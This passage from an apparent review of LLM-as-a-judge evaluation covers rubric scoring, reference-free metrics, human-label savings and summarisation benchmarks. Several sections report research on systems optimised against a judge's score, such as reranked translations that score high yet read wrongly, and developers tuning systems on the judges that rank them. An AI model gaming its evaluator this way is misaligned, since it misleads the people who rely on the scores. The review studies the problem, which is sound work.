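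The score is (5 − 4) / 8 = 0.125. If the judge overlooks the invented apology, the score is 5 / 8 = 0.625. A wrong verdict changes the score by the absolute value of that criterion's points divided by the total positive points. Single errors therefore matter most in short rubrics, which is one reason researchers also check judges' verdicts individually.

Overlapping criteria can magnify the effect, because one omission can count under two of them. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) shows four criteria for a conversation about a haemophilia patient whose blood pressure keeps falling. A response gets +10 if it advises calling for help in the first sentence or two, and −10 if it fails to direct the user to emergency help. It gets +7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation and +8 for giving a specific dose of the clotting factor. The example response mentioned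 fluids but gave no dose and didn't advise calling for help, so it got 7 − 10 = −3 points out of a possible 25, or −0.12. An opening sentence that told the user to call the emergency team would have earned 10 points and avoided the 10-point penalty, raising the score to 17 / 25, or 0.68.

Scores described as following HealthBench may be calculated differently. HealthBench's official formula clips only the average, while Ravichandran and colleagues set each negative response score to zero before averaging. For two responses scoring -0.12 and 0.60, the official average is 0.24 and theirs is 0.30. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a test of how well systems summarise clinical evidence, follows HealthBench's scoring but also sets each negative response score to zero. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), HealthBench Professional, a later version of the benchmark, adjusts scores for length before averaging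 them.

Negative criteria also need careful wording. *EvidenceAgentBench* penalizes refusing to answer, and it tested its rubric by giving the judge an empty answer. On 14 of 30 items, the judge treated the empty answer as a refusal and applied the penalty. *EvidenceAgentBench* then rewrote the criterion to require an explicit refusal, and on the final check the judge correctly marked all 745 criteria "not met" for the empty answer.

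A rubric also needs a rule for criteria that the judge can't assess. Rao and Callison-Burch's open-source toolkit, Autorubric, lets the judge answer "cannot assess" and lets the user choose how that answer affects the score. If the judge gives that answer for the +3 criterion in the table, counting the criterion as zero leaves the score at 0.125. Skipping it removes its 3 points from the denominator and raises the score to 1 / 5, or 0.2.

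### When a rubric contains part of the answer

To apply the criterion "Gives the length of the closure", the judge has to find the six months in the article. The criterion "States that the bridge will close for six months" includes the answer, so the judge can check the summary without the article, which is close to comparing the summary with a reference.

HealthBench has criteria of both kinds. A judge without medical knowledge can check whether a response mentions fluid resuscitation, because a physician has already decided that a good answer should. The criterion about the clotting factor requires a specific dose but doesn't give the correct one, so a judge that applies it literally will accept a wrong dose.

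A rubric like this is not a full reference, because it isn't itself a good answer, but it contains part of what a reference would. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) gave its judge, GPT-5 mini, the response and one criterion but not the user's question. That can only work if the criterion itself contains the standard for a good answer. Some criteria are taken directly from reference material. *The Rules of the Game* describes RefGrader, which derives criteria for mathematical proofs from reference solutions, and Search-Gen-V, which turns facts from retrieved documents into criteria. The judge's prompt then contains some of the reference's content without showing all of it.

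Differences in criteria can make studies hard to compare. Suppose one study asks a judge whether medical answers are accurate, and another gives its judge a physician's list of required facts. If the second judge agrees more closely with experts, the list may be the reason. A fair comparison gives both judges the same criteria. It also helps to report who wrote the criteria and what information they had. Grading without references saves people from writing an answer for every prompt, but writing a rubric for each prompt brings back much of that work.

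A rubric criterion can accept different wordings of the same idea, such as "close" and "shut", which a comparison with a reference answer may penalize. Rubrics can still leave out good content or demand too much. Tkachenko and colleagues found that the human-written responses supplied with HealthBench do not score highly on its rubrics. This could mean that the responses are mediocre or that the rubrics ask for more than a good short answer needs.

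### Rubrics written by models

Expert rubrics are expensive, and developers who train models on rubric scores may need thousands of them. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) used a framework called GER-Eval to test whether models can write their own. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B each wrote general rubrics of about five to eight criteria from a task description, sometimes with examples. Models then scored responses with these rubrics.

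On USR, a dialogue dataset, the models agreed well when they applied Llama's rubric, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73 to 0.81 depending on the criterion. With GPT-4o's rubric, alpha ranged from 0.39 for creativity to 0.78 for depth. Agreement was much lower on SumPubMed, a set of biomedical summaries, where alpha was between −0.11 and 0.18 for every criterion in both rubrics.

Siro and colleagues conclude that models struggle when grading requires facts and specialist knowledge. That is probably part of the explanation, but alpha was also close to zero for clarity, which requires less medical knowledge. Alpha may also be low because the summaries received very similar scores. On SumPubMed, GPT-4o's scores with and without examples agreed in 92% of cases but had a correlation of only 0.53, which would happen if most summaries got the same score.

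When the models applied human-written rubrics, their scores had a Spearman correlation with human ratings of 0.77 to 0.82 on USR, but only −0.09 to 0.30 on the biomedical summaries in SumPubMed. The models therefore had trouble applying the criteria to these summaries even when humans had written them.

For rubrics that address a single prompt, who writes them matters much more. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of responses with a known human preference. The pairs were chosen to be hard, and in many of them the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. For each prompt, two annotators independently wrote 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged the lists. Seven judges then chose the better response with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the human-written one.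 The table shows accuracy for four of the judges.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Accuracy can fall below 50% because many pairs were designed to mislead. All seven judges were 22 to 28 points more accurate with human rubrics than with their own. Using more computation on model-written rubrics hardly helped. GPT-4o mini reached 48.0% with 4 sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two randomly chosen human criteria.

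One prompt asked for Java code to convert every possible SQL query into the format used by MongoDB, another database. The human rubric required the response to acknowledge that covering all cases is unrealistic. The model-written rubric required particular software libraries and was written as if full coverage were possible, so it favoured a response that falsely promised to handle everything over one that was honest about handling only a subset. Another user asked what the savings on 120,000 would be over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric rewarded asking for the rate, while the model-written rubric rewarded correct arithmetic with an invented rate.

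In both examples, the human rubric contains the main insight needed to choose the right response. The gap therefore measures both the skill of choosing good criteria and the value of giving the judge part of the answer. Zhang and colleagues can't separate the two because they didn't test judges that received the same insight in another form, such as a reference answer.

A judge can also reach a bad verdict with a good rubric. One prompt required a real NFL quarterback and a screenplay format. The judge detected that both responses failed the quarterback requirement, then picked the one that met more criteria overall, as if that requirement were optional.

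Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, nearly closed the RubricBench gap without writing new rubrics for each prompt. They started from HelpSteer3, a dataset of about 36,600 prompts with a preferred and a rejected response. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, proposed criteria that distinguish the two responses in each pair. These went into a shared bank of about 1,000 criteria, from which a small neural network selects six for a new prompt. The method compares responses r<sub>a</sub> and r<sub>b</sub> by

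$$F(x,r_a,r_b)=\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,w_i\,z_i(x,r_a,r_b)$$

Here x is the prompt, α<sub>i</sub> measures how relevant criterion i is to it, and w<sub>i</sub> is the criterion's general importance. The judge's verdict z<sub>i</sub> starts at +1 if only r<sub>a</sub> meets the criterion, −1 if only r<sub>b</sub> does, and 0 if both or neither do. The judge also picks the better response on that criterion, which adds 0.25 to z<sub>i</sub> if it picks r<sub>a</sub> and subtracts 0.25 if it picks r<sub>b</sub>. If F is positive, r<sub>a</sub> wins.

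Training adjusts the relevance and importance values so that the preferred responses score higher. For pairs that are ranked incorrectly or nearly tied, the model then generates plausible but worse responses to the same prompts, and training adds criteria that capture the difference. The name comes from support vector machines, classifiers whose dividing line depends on the examples closest to it.

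GPT-OSS-120B judged RubricBench with 59.0% accuracy using rubrics it wrote itself, 82.8% using Support Vector Rubrics and 83.1% using human rubrics. When Sun and colleagues gave the six selected criteria equal weight, accuracy fell to 64.3%, so most of the gain depends on weights learned from human preferences. On safety prompts, the method was less accurate than human rubrics (83.8% against 92.5%). With four other judges, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the bank reached between 77% and 83%.

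One reason for caution about this result is that HelpSteer3 is also a source of RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, but the method may still have learned preferences particular to that source. The gain also almost disappears on more ordinary comparisons. The judge averaged 87.2% across the categories of RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench with Support Vector Rubrics, and 87.0% with no rubric. A poor rubric can be worse than none, since the judge averaged only 78.5% with rubrics it wrote itself.

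Matching human preferences between two responses is also easier than reproducing an expert's ranking of many. Tkachenko and colleagues had GPT-5.1 draft five rubrics per prompt and kept the one that best separated a strong model's responses from a weak model's. Further steps added missing criteria and removed those that a weak or evasive response could satisfy. They then ranked eight responses per prompt, from models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, once with the generated rubric and once with an expert one. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.428 across four benchmarks, up from 0.359 with a first-draft rubric. On HealthBench it was 0.388. With only eight responses, a few swaps between close competitors can lower the correlation sharply, but these correlations are still too low to treat the two kinds of rubric as interchangeable.

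### Fixed wording, checked evidence and calibration

A judge can also misapply a well-written rubric by reading it differently each time or by being stricter than people. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, address both problems with a procedure called RULERS. A language model first turns the human rubric into a checklist with rules about what counts as evidence. The software then reuses this checklist unchanged for every response.

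The judge then scores each item on the checklist 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present, and cites evidence from the response. A program checks that each citation follows the rules for that item. This can catch an invented quotation, but a real quotation may still fail to justify the score. The score for each quality is the sum of its item scores divided by the maximum possible sum, so items scored 2, 1 and 0 give 3 / 6, or 0.5.

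The last step is calibration on 200 responses that people have scored. RULERS fits a regression that predicts the human score from the judge's results. It then maps the predictions onto the distribution of human scores, so that a response in the top tenth of the predictions gets a score from the top tenth of human scores. The judge still gets no reference answer, but the final score depends on human ratings of other responses.

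The table shows the results with GPT-4o mini as the judge, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. Hong and colleagues also calibrated two simpler methods, a direct overall score and CheckEval, on the same 200 examples. CheckEval turns criteria into a list of questions.

| Task | Direct score | Direct, calibrated | CheckEval, calibrated | RULERS |
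|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.708 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.328 | 0.529 |
| Summaries | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.389 | 0.398 |
| Text from structured data | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.582 | 0.614 |

Calibration alone explains part of every gain. RULERS has a clear further advantage on the two essay tasks, but on summaries it beats the calibrated CheckEval by only 0.009, with a standard error of about 0.03 on each figure. With Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as judges, CheckEval beat RULERS on summaries even without calibration. The comparison also favours RULERS because its regression receives several scores per response and can learn how much each should count, while the regressions for the simpler methods receive only one.

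Hong and colleagues also removed each step, one at a time. On the argumentative essays, kappa fell from 0.708 to 0.677 without the fixed checklist, 0.683 without the evidence and 0.657 without the distribution matching. The standard errors for these reduced versions were between 0.04 and 0.06, so it isn't clear from these figures how much any single step contributes.

Autorubric has optional settings for many of the same safeguards. It sends each criterion to the judge separately, shuffles the order of answer options, asks for a short explanation of every verdict and can combine several judges' verdicts by vote. It can also put graded examples in the prompt. On chemistry exam answers with yes-or-no criteria, five examples raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%. Of 819 verdicts, 54 changed from wrong to right and 32 from right to wrong. An older, much smaller model that other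 researchers had trained on this task reached 86.8%.

On CHARM-100, the default settings raised exact agreement by 3.1 points for Gemini 3 Flash, 2.7 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.2 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with a version without safeguards. The choice of judge mattered far more. With the default settings, the three models reached 60.4%, 51.0% and 19.4% agreement, respectively. A majority vote of the three reached 57.1%, worse than Gemini alone. Rao and Callison-Burch ran each setting only once, so differences of a few points may be noise.

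Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each graded three AI research assistants, from OpenAI, Google and xAI, on 65 questions, using 931 criteria that AI researchers had written. They ranked the three systems in the same order. But OpenAI's system scored 0.620 with Claude and 0.771 with Gemini, although the criteria, points and formula were the same.

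## Theoretical limits of a score computed without a reference

Better prompts, rubrics and calibration make a judge more accurate, but some limits may remain however carefully developers build it. Researchers have argued that high scores stop indicating high quality once people optimise for them, that a judge can't check a claim against facts it doesn't have, and that a judge can replace only some of the human labels an evaluation needs.

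### Every metric has a favourite output

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, start from what a reference-free metric takes as input. A translation or summarisation system reads an input x and looks for a good output y. A reference-free metric M gives a score to any such pair and needs nothing else. Anyone who has the metric can therefore use it as a generator, by searching for the output with the highest score:

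$$g_M(x) = \arg\max_{y} M(x, y)$$

A metric that also needs a reference can't work this way on a new input, because nobody has written the reference yet.

Deutsch and colleagues draw three conclusions. First, developers can raise the score at test time by searching harder, without improving the system. Second, the metric favours systems similar to its own model, because their outputs are close to the top-scoring output. Third, the metric can rank human text below machine text, because even an output better than the top-scoring one gets a lower score. Only the first conclusion follows directly from the formula. The second assumes that scores fall gradually as outputs become less like the top-scoring one, and the third assumes that the top-scoring output is worse than what people write.

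They tested the argument on three metrics. Prism-src scores a translation by its average log-probability under a translation model, so they ran that model with beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial translations at each step. For COMET-QE, they generated a list of translations with a strong system and chose the highest-scoring one (reranking). For QuestEval, a question-answering metric for summaries, they built each summary by repeatedly adding the article sentence that raised the score most. They compared the results with systems from WMT'19, a translation competition, and with summarisation systems from SummEval and REALSumm, two collections of rated news summaries.

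The optimised outputs got the highest score in every comparison. On German to English, the best competing system scored 0.347 on COMET-QE, and reranking scored 0.478. Yet reference-based metrics often rated the optimised outputs average or worse. On REALSumm, the summaries optimised for QuestEval were among the worst by ROUGE on word pairs.

For example, in one German sentence a man isn't ill but has a bad "Kater", which can mean a hangover or a tomcat. Prism-src gave −0.4 to the optimised translation, which said he had "only one powerful cat", and a worse score of −1.6 to the human translation, which used "hangover".

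Prism-src scored the human translations below the output of all but one of the German-to-English systems, and QuestEval scored the human summaries below the output of nearly all the summarisation systems. Deutsch and colleagues suspect that these metrics give higher scores to patterns they share with the systems, because both learned from similar data. COMET-QE, which learned from human ratings that included ratings of human translations, showed less of this bias.

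Another test used each metric's optimised outputs in place of human references. For translation, the BERTScore results against these outputs correlated at 0.95 with the systems' Prism-src scores and 0.92 with their COMET-QE scores. A similar test of QuestEval, which used a question-answering metric for the comparison, gave a correlation of 0.88. Deutsch and colleagues conclude that scoring without a reference is roughly the same as comparing each system's output with the one the metric scores highest.

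A high correlation between the two scores is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because good systems will do well on both if both measure quality reasonably well. Deutsch and colleagues also discuss an earlier analysis by Agrawal and colleagues, who found no sign that Prism-src ranked systems too high because their output resembled its own.

### What people thought of the optimised outputs

Deutsch and colleagues collected no new human ratings, because a fair comparison would have meant rating all the competing systems again. They relied on reference-based metrics, which can penalise a good translation for unusual wording. Three other studies did collect human ratings. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (*High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, 2021) and Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, 2022) reranked translations with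 COMET-QE. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (*Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, 2025) reranked translations by Qwen2.5 models with CometKiwi, a newer metric of the same family. The table shows the average human ratings. Each study used its own scale, and higher is always better.

| Study | Task | Metric | Candidates | Without reranking | With reranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
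| Freitag and colleagues | English to German | COMET-QE (2020) | 1,000 | 4.47 | 4.05 |
| Freitag and colleagues | English to German | COMET-QE (2021) | 1,000 | 4.47 | 3.44 |
| Fernandes and colleagues | English to Russian | COMET-QE | 200 | 3.62 | 3.25 |
| Fernandes and colleagues | English to French | COMET-QE | 200 | 3.92 | 3.63 |
| Tan and colleagues | English to Japanese, 3B model | CometKiwi | 1,024 | 45.7 | 62.2 |
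| Tan and colleagues | English to Japanese, 72B model | CometKiwi | 1,024 | 69.4 | 74.6 |

The COMET-QE results support Deutsch and colleagues. Training on human ratings did not keep the metric reliable once people searched for the translations it scored highest. Freitag and colleagues found that some of the chosen translations had nothing to do with the source sentence. A long list of candidates makes such errors likely. If a metric badly overrates one candidate in 500, a list of 10 has a 2% chance of containing such a candidate, and a list of 1,000 has an 86% chance.

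In contrast to the other two studies, reranking with CometKiwi raised the human ratings for all five model sizes, and the 72-billion-parameter model's translations were rated above the human reference translations, which averaged 73.5. Part of the difference comes from the baseline, because Tan and colleagues compared reranking with a single random sample, which is easier to beat than the beam search used in the other two studies. They also had people rate only 50 passages per condition. Still, it is hard to explain how the reranked translations matched the human ones if the translations CometKiwi scored highest were bad.

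CometKiwi seems to have failed on Icelandic, which the Qwen models write poorly. As the number of candidates grew, the translations CometKiwi scored highest mixed in words from other languages, such as Chinese. Its scores and those of the other neural metrics rose, while word overlap with the references fell for all but the largest model.

Developers can also reduce the damage without a human reference for each new input. Fernandes and colleagues combined four reference-free metrics and tuned the weights on other texts that had references. Reranking with the combined score raised the average human rating on all four tasks, but only two of the gains were statistically significant. Freitag and colleagues filtered out strange candidates by choosing the one BLEURT rated most similar to the others, which raised the human rating from 4.47 to 4.67.

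### How far this applies to prompted judges

A prompted judge reads an article and a summary and returns a score, so for any article some summary must also score highest. The same is true of a person who rates summaries without a reference, and if that person judges well, the highest-scoring summary is excellent. Whether a judge's highest-scoring summary is bad therefore depends on the judge, and only experiments can show it.

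The argument fits some judges better than others. GPTScore works much like Prism-src, so it gives the highest score to the text its model would be most likely to write. A judge that writes a score from 1 to 5 can give a 5 to many different summaries, including ones it would never have written. Judging may also be easier than writing. A model can check that an article supports "six months" even if it would have chosen worse facts for its own summary. A later section covers experiments on how much judges prefer their own outputs.

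A system can also optimise for a judge's score. In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) used Prometheus 2 7B to choose among 20 Chinese-to-English translations of each text. The average Prometheus score rose from 3.54 to 4.06. COMET, which compares a translation with both the source and a reference, fell from 81.6 to 80.8, and character overlap with the references fell from 49.8 to 47.0. The score from InstructScore, a second trained judge, rose slightly, so checking the result with this judge would not have revealed a problem. The test had no human ratings, so it doesn't prove that the translations got worse. The selection method also used the other candidates as stand-in references, so judges that compare outputs with references are open to the same kind of optimisation.

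Competition organisers already take precautions. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that some developers may have tuned their systems with the same kinds of judges that score them, which would inflate the results. The organisers therefore combined several metrics and judges, and they let human ratings override the automatic ranking. (A later section covers training on judge scores.)

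Deutsch and colleagues recommend collecting references and using reference-free scores only to diagnose how systems behave, not to measure progress. They accept that a reference has no obvious benefit for judging some qualities, such as whether a summary is faithful to its article. The later evidence supports a narrower rule against evaluating outputs with the score that selected them or a closely related one.

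### Facts the judge doesn't have

A judge works from its prompt and from what it learned in training. If a fact is in neither, the verdict can't depend on it. Information theory has a general form of this rule, the data-processing inequality. Let T be the fact that decides the correct verdict, J everything the judge has, and V its verdict. Then

$$I(T;V) \le I(T;J)$$

The mutual information I(T;V) measures how much knowing the verdict V reduces uncertainty about the fact T. The verdict can't contain more information about the fact than the judge started with, however large the model is or however long it reasons.

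Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, give an example from a system that retrieves passages and answers from them. A user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The system replied that the passages didn't say. There are two possible cases:

| | What the passages say | Correct verdict on the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Nothing about cost | Pass |
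| Case 2 | $100 to $300 per square foot | Fail |

A judge that sees only the question and the reply gets the same prompt in both cases, so it is equally likely to pass the reply in each. If the cases are equally common, it will be right half the time whatever it does. If Case 1 makes up 70% of such replies, the judge can reach 70% accuracy by passing them all, but then it misses every error. Knowing typical building costs doesn't solve the problem, because the judge still doesn't know what these passages said. (In the real example, they did give a price range.)

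The judge here is missing the source it needs. A reference would help only if it happened to mention the cost. The judge may not need the whole source, however. Kumar and colleagues show that it can treat two versions of a source as the same if every response deserves the same verdict under both. For this reply, the only relevant fact about the source is whether its passages give a cost. A later section covers experiments that withhold or shorten the source.

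The inequality also doesn't account for how hard the information is to use. The answer to an arithmetic problem follows from the problem, so a reference answer adds no information, but it still helps a judge that can't do the calculation. In translation, a reference may make little difference to a strong model that can read both languages. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) ran Gemini 3 Flash as a judge with and without references, and the judge's correlation with human ratings changed by less than 0.07. A reference does add information when the verdict depends on a choice that the prompt leaves out, such as which facts a newspaper's editor considers most important.

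### How many human labels a judge can save

Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and grades other models by comparing their answers with its own. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets those 80 plus 10 more. Model A disagrees with the judge on 5 questions and model B on 10, so the judge gives A 95% and B 90%, although B is better. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that on yes-or-no questions the ranking is always reversed if every model is right on every question the judge gets right.

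High agreement with people doesn't rule out such errors. A judge that agrees with human labels 85% of the time could score a model up to 15 points too high or too low, so it could rank two models in the wrong order even if they are up to 30 points apart.

Researchers can correct the average score with a small number of human labels. Suppose the judge passes 70% of 10,000 responses. People then label another 100 responses and pass 62 of them, while the judge passes 68. The judge is about 6 points too generous, so the corrected estimate is 64%. This is called prediction-powered inference. In general, the estimate is

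$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - \tilde{s}_j)$$

Here s̃ is the judge's verdict and s is the human label, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The first sum covers the N responses that only the judge graded, and the second covers the n responses with human labels. The correction removes the judge's bias on average, but with only 100 labels the correction is uncertain.

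More judge verdicts can't remove that uncertainty. Dorner and colleagues measure the benefit of the judge by a factor τ. If τ is 1.5, then 100 human labels plus the judge give as precise an estimate as 150 human labels alone. The factor depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the human labels:

$$\tau \le \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

To get the most from the method, researchers must give the judge less weight when it predicts the labels poorly.

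The main theorem is about a judge that is no better than the model it evaluates. It assumes that the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model's responses are correct. Then ρ² is at most 0.5 and τ at most 2, so the judge can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

Suppose the model is right 80% of the time and the judge agrees with people 80% of the time. The savings depend on where the judge makes its mistakes:

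| Judge's mistakes in 100 responses (80 right, 20 wrong) | ρ² | Largest possible τ |
|---|---|---|
| Fails 20 right responses and passes no wrong ones | 0.375 | 1.60 |
| Fails 16 right responses and passes 4 wrong ones | 0.265 | 1.36 |
| Passes everything | 0 | 1.00 |

The first row is the best case. The proof implies that when the two percentages are equal, the largest possible factor is twice that percentage, so it is 1.8 at 90% and approaches 2 only as both percentages approach 100%.

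The theorem also assumes that scores are pass or fail, that people label a random sample, and that the estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. The method must also not use the content of the prompts to predict where the judge is likely to fail. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for prediction-powered inference when the judge gives probabilities.

The limit of 2 doesn't apply when the judge is better at judging than the model is at the task. If a model is right half the time and the judge correctly labels 90% of both right and wrong responses, τ can reach 2.8. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the general limit is 4. The theorem is therefore most restrictive for new models that are better than any available judge, and least restrictive for weak models and for tasks where checking is easy.

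In practice the savings are often smaller. Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible factor on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges. It stayed below 2, often well below, except when strong judges graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it was below 2 for all six models. In the earlier studies they review, the method rarely increased the effective number of labels by more than 50%.

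The same formula shows roughly how much other judges can increase the effective number of human labels. The 12 models that graded Portuguese school essays had correlations of 0.47 to 0.56 with the human scores, so they could increase it by a factor of at most 1.3 to 1.5. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) suggests using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4 (a factor of at most 1.67 at the threshold) and considers it too poor to use below 0.2 (at most 1.25). The paper also warns against treating high agreement as a reason to skip the correction. In its simulations, tests on raw judge scores produced false findings, and for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

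Another correction estimates how often the judge recognises good responses and bad ones, then uses these two rates to infer the true score from the judge's pass rate. With a weak judge, this can be less precise than using human labels alone. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that such a correction beats human labels alone only for certain combinations of the two rates and the true score. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the conditions under which prediction-powered inference is more precise than this kind of correction.

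Researchers can also choose more carefully which responses people label. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends collecting more human ratings for the kinds of evaluation where the judge predicts those ratings poorly. Dorner and colleagues tested a related approach by treating the 57 subjects in MMLU separately. When GPT-4 judged the stronger Claude model, the largest possible factor was higher in most subjects than for the test as a whole, but below 2 in all of them.

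## Summarisation: comparison with human ratings

To grade a summary, a judge reads the article, the summary and the criteria. Most studies use one of two sets of criteria. The older set comes from SummEval, a collection of rated news summaries, and has four criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. The newer set has three, each scored as a percentage based on many small yes-or-no checks.

| Set | Criterion | What it asks |
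|---|---|---|
| SummEval | Coherence | Do the sentences build an organised whole? |
| SummEval | Consistency | Does the article support every statement? |
| SummEval | Fluency | Is each sentence well written and grammatical? |
| SummEval | Relevance | Does the summary give the important content and nothing else? |
| Percentages | Faithfulness | What share of the sentences is free of factual errors? |
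| Percentages | Completeness | What share of the article's key facts does the summary give? |
| Percentages | Conciseness | What share of the sentences contains a key fact? |

Faithfulness means the same as consistency, while completeness and conciseness divide relevance into two separate scores. This is useful because a low relevance score doesn't show whether a summary leaves out too much or includes too much. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) chose the percentages in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* because they think qualities such as coherence and relevance lack clear, measurable criteria.

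### Checking claims against the article

Suppose a program summarises the bridge story in three sentences: "The harbour bridge will close for six months. The mayor has apologised. Residents can take the ferry." The article mentions the ferry in passing but does not mention an apology. Its key facts are the closure, its six-month length and the rust. Two of the three sentences are free of errors, so faithfulness is 67%. The summary gives two of the three key facts, so completeness is also 67%. Only the first sentence contains a key fact, so conciseness is 33%.

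The sentence about the mayor looks plausible, so a judge can catch the error only by reading the article. Comparing the sentences with the editor's summary ("The harbour bridge will close for six months of repairs") wouldn't distinguish the false one from the true one, because it mentions neither an apology nor a ferry.

The faithfulness score also depends on the size of the unit checked. If the program joins its first two sentences with "and", a sentence-level check marks the whole new sentence as wrong. Faithfulness then falls from 67% to 50%, although the summary still makes the same claims.

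Researchers automated this kind of check before prompted judges existed. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, built QAGS, a question-answering metric like QuestEval. Its score is the average word overlap between answers drawn from the article and answers drawn from the summary. In their example, a summary of a rugby match says that Kevin Sinfield scored his first try of the season. The question of who scored it gets the answer "Kevin Sinfield" from the summary and "Joel Moon" from the article, so it scores zero.

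Wang and colleagues collected human ratings to test the metric. Later studies have used these ratings, also called QAGS, to test judges. Three crowdworkers read each article and decided whether each sentence of its summary was consistent with it. Each summary's label is the share of its sentences that the majority judged consistent. The ratings cover 235 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 239 from XSUM, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries. The workers agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51 on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries and 0.34 on XSUM.

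XSUM's reference summaries are the articles' own first sentences, which the dataset separates from the rest of the text. Some facts, such as people's first names, appear only in those sentences, so raters could not tell whether a program had invented them. Wang and colleagues therefore put the first sentence back, so the source text for XSUM contains the reference.

### SummEval and the first results with GPT-4

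For *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) took 100 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and collected a summary of each from 16 systems dating from 2017 to 2019. Three summarisation experts and five crowdworkers rated each of the 1,600 summaries on all four qualities.

The experts and crowdworkers often gave very different scores. The experts gave a clean summary of a story about a guard who slipped outside Buckingham Palace 5.0 for all four qualities, while the crowdworkers gave it 3.4 to 3.8. A second summary, which contains the phrase "caught on camera camera camera", averaged 1.7 for fluency from the experts and 2.8 from the crowdworkers. The experts also gave low scores to some human-written references. One, which ends by telling readers to click for the latest Manchester United news, got 2.0 for consistency and 2.3 for relevance.

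Fabbri and colleagues used the expert ratings to test metrics, and most later work has done the same. In 2023, Liu and colleagues compared G-Eval with earlier metrics on SummEval and QAGS. The table shows Spearman correlations between the metrics' scores and the human ratings of individual summaries.

| Metric | SummEval (average) | QAGS, CNN and Daily Mail | QAGS, XSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE on word pairs | 0.205 | 0.418 | 0.083 |
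| BERTScore | 0.225 | 0.505 | 0.008 |
| BARTScore | 0.385 | 0.680 | 0.159 |
| UniEval | 0.474 | 0.662 | 0.488 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.401 | 0.516 | 0.406 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.514 | 0.685 | 0.537 |

BARTScore uses the probability that a pretrained model assigns to the text, and UniEval is a model trained to answer questions about a text's quality. ROUGE on single words scored 0.192 on SummEval, even worse than ROUGE on word pairs.

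GPT-4 had the highest correlation in every column, and the gap to ROUGE is very large. The gap to UniEval, a much smaller model, is only 0.02 to 0.05. For coherence the two were almost equal (0.582 and 0.575), and most of GPT-4's lead on SummEval came from relevance (0.547 against 0.426). The choice of statistic matters too. On the CNN and Daily Mail part of QAGS, BARTScore had a higher Pearson correlation than GPT-4, 0.735 against 0.631. Since Chiang and Lee could not reproduce G-Eval's published figures, these results show that prompting could match the best trained metrics of the time, but not that it was clearly better. (A later section covers GPT-4's higher scores for model-written summaries.)

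### Other subjects, languages and lengths

SummEval and QAGS contain only English news, and their summaries come from systems that are now obsolete. Min and colleagues built a newer test with 25 documents from each of six fields: news, medical research, government reports, booking conversations, meetings and interviews. They translated all 150 into Chinese. Eight systems, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, summarised the English versions, and seven also summarised the Chinese ones.

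Min and colleagues needed lists of key facts to measure completeness and conciseness. They studied human-written summaries to identify what matters in each field, such as the background of a news story or the decisions of a meeting. GPT-4o then extracted matching facts from each document, and three models voted on which to keep. Like the prompt-specific rubrics described earlier, these lists specify in advance what a good summary should mention.

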